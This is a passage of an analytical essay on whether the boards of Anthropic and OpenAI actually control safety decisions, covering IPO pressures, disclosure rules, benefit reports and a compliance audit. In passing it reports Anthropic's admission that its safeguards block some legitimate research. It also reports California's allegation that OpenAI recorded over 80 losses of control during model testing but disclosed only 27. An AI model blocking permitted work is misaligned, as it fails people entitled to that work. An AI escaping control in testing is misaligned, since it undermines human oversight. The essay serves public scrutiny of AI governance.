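If Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion, a 5% fall in its share price would wipe out $100 billion of that value. Delaying the hypothetical model in the earlier example would cost $1 billion in profit, but stockholders could lose far more on paper if they took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind. Directors who could easily accept the lost profit might find it much harder to ignore the fall in the share price.

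Employees will feel this pressure more as they become able to sell. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders and other large holders up to a year. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading. For the next year, many people at Anthropic will therefore have a large personal interest in the share price on a particular date.

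Anthropic's contracts may put more commercial pressure on it than its stockholders do. By the time of its amended prospectus, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford a two-month delay. A pause of a year or more would be much harder, because the payments would continue without revenue from new models.

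Stockholders can also sue, though Delaware's PBC law makes a suit over a delay made for safety weak. Anthropic would face a more dangerous suit if it had told investors that its safeguards worked and an incident later showed that it knew they didn't. Federal securities law lets investors sue over misleading statements, and they can use the fall in the share price to help measure their loss. The risk of such suits gives managers a reason to be honest about safety, but also to keep their statements vague.

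Investors who can't remove a mission board may sell their holdings instead, as the case of the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's shows. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Seven American states then sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that the directors could do great damage to Unilever and that nobody could easily remove them, which he called "an ill-considered arrangement".

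In 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local licensee over the objection of Ben & Jerry's board, and the ice cream stayed on sale there. The board kept its formal powers but lost the part of the business where it had tried to use them. A mission board at an AI company therefore needs control over sales and licenses of important models as well as over its own membership. OpenAI's change-of-control rule would apply much more clearly to a sale of the whole company than to a license for a single model.

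### What a listing forces a company to disclose

A listing also gives outsiders information that AI companies did not have to disclose while private. Anthropic's prospectus came with 33 exhibits. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), they show that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, and that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The revenue targets are particularly relevant to safety because a director considering a delay would want to know whether it could jeopardize that funding.

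Federal rules will keep some of this information current. A listed company generally has four business days to report a director's departure. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director sends about it. Once listed, Anthropic would therefore have to describe the disagreement if two of its trust-elected directors resigned because management had ignored their safety concerns. A public company also has to tell stockholders about a proposed charter amendment and report the result, so it can't drop its benefit status the way xAI did.

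These disclosure rules exist to protect investors, so they cover safety only where it matters to investors. A dangerous near miss that cost Anthropic nothing might never appear in a filing. But compulsory disclosure of how the company is controlled is a large improvement, and the prospectus covers that subject in the most detail. The board also faces pressure over the share price, but the founders' votes and the trust leave the directors reasonably free to resist it if they want to.

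### OpenAI's plans to list

OpenAI is still private. On June 8, 2026, it disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, explaining that it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). A company can revise such a draft privately with the regulator, but must publish it at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

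Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). On November 4, its president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference that he expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Being ready does not commit OpenAI to listing, and it has not announced a date.

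To list its shares, OpenAI would have to publicly file its certificate of incorporation and bylaws. These should clarify the Foundation's control, including whether investors can remove a director and how many votes it takes to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI might also have to file the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, if the contract is material to investors.

OpenAI could sell shares to the public without weakening the Foundation's right to appoint directors. It could probably use the same Nasdaq exemption for controlled companies as Anthropic does, though the California agreement would still require an independent nominating committee.

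The listing would also give the states back some of the leverage they lost when the restructuring closed. OpenAI would have to describe California's lawsuit over Hugging Face to investors, who would probably prefer to see it settled first. Bonta and Jennings could then ask for terms that the 2025 agreements left out, such as a duty to report safety incidents to them or a rule barring the Foundation from giving up its Class N stock without their consent.

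## Checking from outside whether the board is in control

A prospectus or a state agreement can show what powers a board has, but not whether the directors use them when management objects. Outsiders have to infer that from benefit reports, court testimony, critics' reviews and the companies' announcements.

### Four questions for each control

An assessor can take one control at a time, such as the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to halt a release, and ask:

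1. Does the control exist in a binding document?
2. Have the people who hold it used it?
3. Did they use it against a commercial interest?
4. Can an outsider confirm the answers?

A corporate charter, a contract or a signed agreement with a state binds a company, but a policy that managers can rewrite does not, even if it is stricter. Anthropic's former pledge to pause development was a policy of this kind.

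A board has used its control only if its directors acted. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's claim that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The claim is believable, but the article doesn't connect the pause with the directors.

To judge whether a decision went against a commercial interest, the assessor needs to know what management wanted beforehand and what the company gave up. If engineers were still repairing a model when a committee asked for another week, the company gave up nothing by waiting.

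An outsider's ability to confirm an answer depends largely on what the source risks by being wrong. A witness who lies under oath commits perjury, and investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. A company takes less risk when it chooses which incidents to announce. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, OpenAI's public announcements left out about two-thirds of these incidents.

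The assessor should also keep "unknown" separate from "no", because a control that nobody has used may be weak or may not have been needed.

### Benefit reports

Section 366 of the Delaware statute requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must cover the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the statute does not require an outside audit. An AI company could therefore report how many patients its models had helped and leave out every safety decision.

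Ebrahim (2026), of Tufts University, also points out that the board decides what to report. He describes PBC reports as annual and public, which is true for OpenAI because of its agreement with California but not for Delaware PBCs in general. Under Delaware law alone, OpenAI Group PBC could probably have waited until October 2027 to report and shown the report only to stockholders.

OpenAI's yearly report under the California agreement must demonstrate progress toward its mission, but it does not have to cover the board, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or safety incidents.

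Anthropic has gone further than Delaware requires by publishing its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and promising a new one every year. The report came out in October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. One of the five goals the company measures itself against is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". On the web page Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, the company explains this as developing and deploying powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms.

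The evidence in the foreword by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is mostly about useful products. For example, security researchers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes an admission that Anthropic's safeguards also block some legitimate research and that verifying a user can take days or weeks. The admission is candid, but it mainly concerns customers who want more access and does not help an assessor find out whether the directors ever refused something management wanted.

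The Long-Term Benefit Trust contributes a closing commentary of about two pages. It would be a good place for the trustees to list each year the directors they elected or removed, the safety information they requested, and any disagreement with management. Without such a fixed list, the company has the "wide leeway" in measuring its own benefit to society that experts described to Boston 25 News.

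### OpenAI's first mission report

Not For Private Gain expected OpenAI's first report around late October 2026. No such report was publicly known by early December. The newest posts on OpenAI's *Global Affairs* page in early November were about AI infrastructure and the power grid. OpenAI could argue that "annually" gives it some time to write the report after the year ends. It may also have published the report somewhere less visible, though a report that people can't find does little to inform the public.

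Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics. There is no report to compare against this list, so the table gives the best public answer on each topic from other sources.

| Topic requested | What is public without the report |
| --- | --- |
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | Only the wording of the state agreements |
| How and when the SSC has used its authority | Testimony about delayed models |
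| Staff, money and technical access for the SSC | No figures |
| How the SSC learned of incidents | Briefings mentioned in July 2026, with no date for the first |
| How directors on both boards handle conflicting duties | A yearly training requirement, but no example of a conflict |
| How OpenAI would stop competing with a safer rival and assist it | The promise is still on its website, without a plan |
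| Whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock-market listing | A listing expected in 2027, on terms not yet public |
| How the company decides that a director is independent | Which Foundation directors it considers independent, but not the standard |

OpenAI could settle the question about scope by publishing the part of its contract that defines the SSC's approval right. Some of the other requests are for facts that only OpenAI has, such as whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The answer would show whether management treats a military contract as a safety matter or purely as business.

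The state agreements don't require OpenAI to cover any of the eight topics. It could publish a long account of its products and grants that covers none of these topics and still fairly claim to have complied.

### The September 2026 audit

Not For Private Gain also checked OpenAI's record on 20 commitments in the state agreements. The review's five signatories work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They campaigned against the restructuring and still call it "a major loss for the public". They are more likely to judge OpenAI too harshly than too generously, so their favorable verdicts are more trustworthy than their unfavorable ones.

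| Verdict | Number | Commitments | What has changed since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; Class N control; mission; publication of the OpenAI Charter; the SSC's power to halt a release | Nothing known |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets; the Foundation's approval rights; the SSC and its contract; its chair's access to meetings; meetings with the states; 21-day notice; directors' training | California alleges that OpenAI withheld information from its investigation |
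| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; independent majority | California has sued over Hugging Face, but on other legal grounds |
| Partly compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | At least eight states have sued over harm from ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and independent committees | Nothing known |
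| Not yet due | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director; first mission report | Paul Christiano joined the board; the report appears to be late |

If Christiano's appointment counts, OpenAI now complies with six of the 20. The lawsuit shouldn't much change the assessment of the mission-only rule, because even a judgment that OpenAI's tests endangered the public wouldn't establish whether its directors had considered stockholders' returns.

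"Presumed compliant" is the largest group because many of the commitments concern private contracts, meetings and training. Outsiders would usually see no evidence either way, so the reviewers assumed that OpenAI had complied unless something suggested otherwise. That is fair for the directors' training, which companies rarely announce. But the SSC's approval right should have been rated "uncertain", because it depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The reviewers gave that rating to the commitment on independent committees for a similar lack of evidence.

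A presumption can also hide a problem that is still developing. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their equity, but has not specified whether its own 5% would be new shares or existing ones. Suppose the Foundation owns 24% of the company. It would keep 22.8% if the company issued new shares, which would dilute every owner, but only 19% if it supplied the whole 5% itself. In the second case, a charity would have paid for a gift that helps the business politically.

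California Attorney General Rob Bonta could reduce how much outsiders have to presume, without OpenAI's help, by confirming whether his office has the SSC contract, whether the regular meetings take place, and whether the Foundation has sent him any 21-day notice. None of this would require him to reveal what OpenAI told him in confidence.

Compliance is also a lower standard than control, and the four questions distinguish the two. OpenAI complies with the rule on Class N stock as long as the Foundation keeps the stock, even if the Foundation never uses it to change anything.

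| Control at OpenAI | Binding document? | Used? | Against a commercial interest? | Can an outsider confirm it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing the company's directors | Yes | Yes, most recently in July 2026 | No known case | Yes |
| Removing the company's directors | Yes | No known case | No known case | A removal would be hard to hide |
| Mission-only rule | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
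| SSC's power to delay or halt a release | Yes | Yes, for delays | Possibly, but the cost is unknown | Partly, from sworn testimony |
| 21 days' notice to the states | Yes | No known occasion | No known occasion | Only by the states |

All five controls exist in binding documents. None has a confirmed use that cost OpenAI a known amount.

### The report card and a wider index

The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 also comes from committed critics, who had written to Bonta in May that the board structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". They conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That judgment is reasonable, given that nine of the board's 11 directors also serve the company.

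Their criticism on safety is less careful. They accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but the change was to a tax form, and the mission in the nonprofit's charter stayed the same. They also write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but elsewhere they give the period as roughly two years. OpenAI dissolved one of the four, the Superalignment team, in May 2024, well before the restructuring. They also say the Foundation must staff the SSC properly, but the agreement requires the company to supply the people and resources.

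Management dissolved the Preparedness team, which worked on catastrophic risks, just before the Hugging Face incident. That is still a bad sign about how the company is run, and someone assessing the board would want to know whether anyone consulted the SSC first.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares companies more systematically in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ overall. The index is useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise, but the overall grade combines governance with subjects such as current harms and information sharing, so two companies with very different boards can get the same grade. The 2025 edition also came before the events of 2026 that tested Anthropic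 and OpenAI most.

The best new evidence of whether a board is in control may come from officials who can demand documents. According to the report card, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 to provide material about their safety incidents and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes projects on models, safeguards and monitoring, so the company's outside assessors won't establish who overruled whom.

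### The four questions at Anthropic

The question about binding documents is easier to answer for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic had to describe its structure to investors in its prospectus.

| Control at Anthropic | Binding document? | Used? | Against a commercial interest? | Can an outsider confirm it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust's power to elect a board majority | Yes | Yes, it has elected four directors | No known case | Yes |
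| Trust's power to remove those directors | Yes | No known case | No known case | Mostly, since a listed company must report departures |
| Directors' duty to balance the public benefit | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Rarely, unless someone sues |
| Safety and risk committee's power over models | No published power to stop a release | Unknown | Unknown | No |

A director's departure is weak evidence that the trust has used its power of removal. The seat that loops listed as vacant in October 2026 appears to be Jay Kreps's, the first director the trust elected. Directors leave boards for many ordinary reasons, so an assessor should not count this as a removal unless the trust, Anthropic or Kreps says it was one.

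The prospectus describes the trust's powers and, reportedly, a way to end them. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics, reports that all seven co-founders and a majority of voting stockholders can together dissolve the trust. If the founders' 50.1% vote counts toward that majority, they could dissolve the trust without any other stockholder's support. The trust's main protection would then be that any one of the seven can refuse.

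Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralize the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. His mention of employees suggests that the founders may need employees' votes as well as their own. A binding document gives the trust its power, but the people the trust is meant to restrain have a lawful way to remove that power.

There is more evidence that Anthropic as a company makes expensive choices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a list from chief executive Dario Amodei that includes delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering out dangerous biology requests, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the US defense department. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices had substantial costs, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

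Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a signatory of the OpenAI audit, whose own list of disappointments included the weaker scaling policy and a draft bill that would have overridden much state AI law. Weighing one list against the other would teach an assessor nothing about the trust, because nobody has shown that the trustees or their directors caused any of these decisions. The delay of Mythos is the most relevant example. If Anthropic disclosed that its directors had required the delay over management's objection, that would be stronger evidence of board control than anything now public about either company.

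### Is nonprofit control illusory?

When OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, dismissed the nonprofit's control of the company as illusory because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (*OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). He expected the Foundation to behave like an ordinary corporate foundation that serves the business.

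Taken literally, Weissman's reason was wrong when he gave it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman against the wishes of the company's staff, investors and main partner. But the board had to take Altman back within days, which supports Weissman's conclusion better than the reason he gave.

Weissman's complaint was that the nonprofit doesn't use its power. The states could answer that they obtained a power to stop releases, which nobody in the company can lawfully override, but this shows only that the nonprofit has power. The best reply is the SSC's two requests to delay models, though it is unclear whether management cared much about either delay.

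The absence of visible conflict is some evidence that a board lacks control, but less than Weissman suggests, because a veto that management respects may leave no public trace. Suppose, with invented figures, that a board in control would publicly overrule management in 30% of years, and a board without control in 5%. After a year with no public overruling, an observer who started at 50% should raise the probability that the board lacks control to about 58%.

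The lack of any public case of the board overruling management is stronger evidence in a troubled year. If a board in control would have had a 60% chance of publicly overruling management in a year like 2026, seeing no case should raise the probability that the board isn't in control to about 70%. But OpenAI doesn't publish its board's disagreements. The public learned about the SSC's delays only because its chair testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Without the trial, Weissman's statement would have looked as strong in 2026 as it did in 2025, and it would have been misleading.

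The SSC's control is better described as "unproven" than "illusory". Weissman's claim applies better to the Foundation's full board, which is not known to have overruled the company since 2023. The May 2025 decision to keep the nonprofit in control is a poor counterexample, because the two attorneys general probably influenced it more than the directors did.

OpenAI's finances may soon provide a better test. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December 2026 that revenue would be their most important business metric, and also told them to resist pressures that get in the way of the mission. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue had stayed near $50 billion through November, about 20% below the company's goal. Under those conditions, delaying an important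 model by two months would hurt the company. If the SSC ordered such a delay against management's wishes, and OpenAI had to disclose it in a prospectus or in court, outsiders would finally have a case that answers all four questions.
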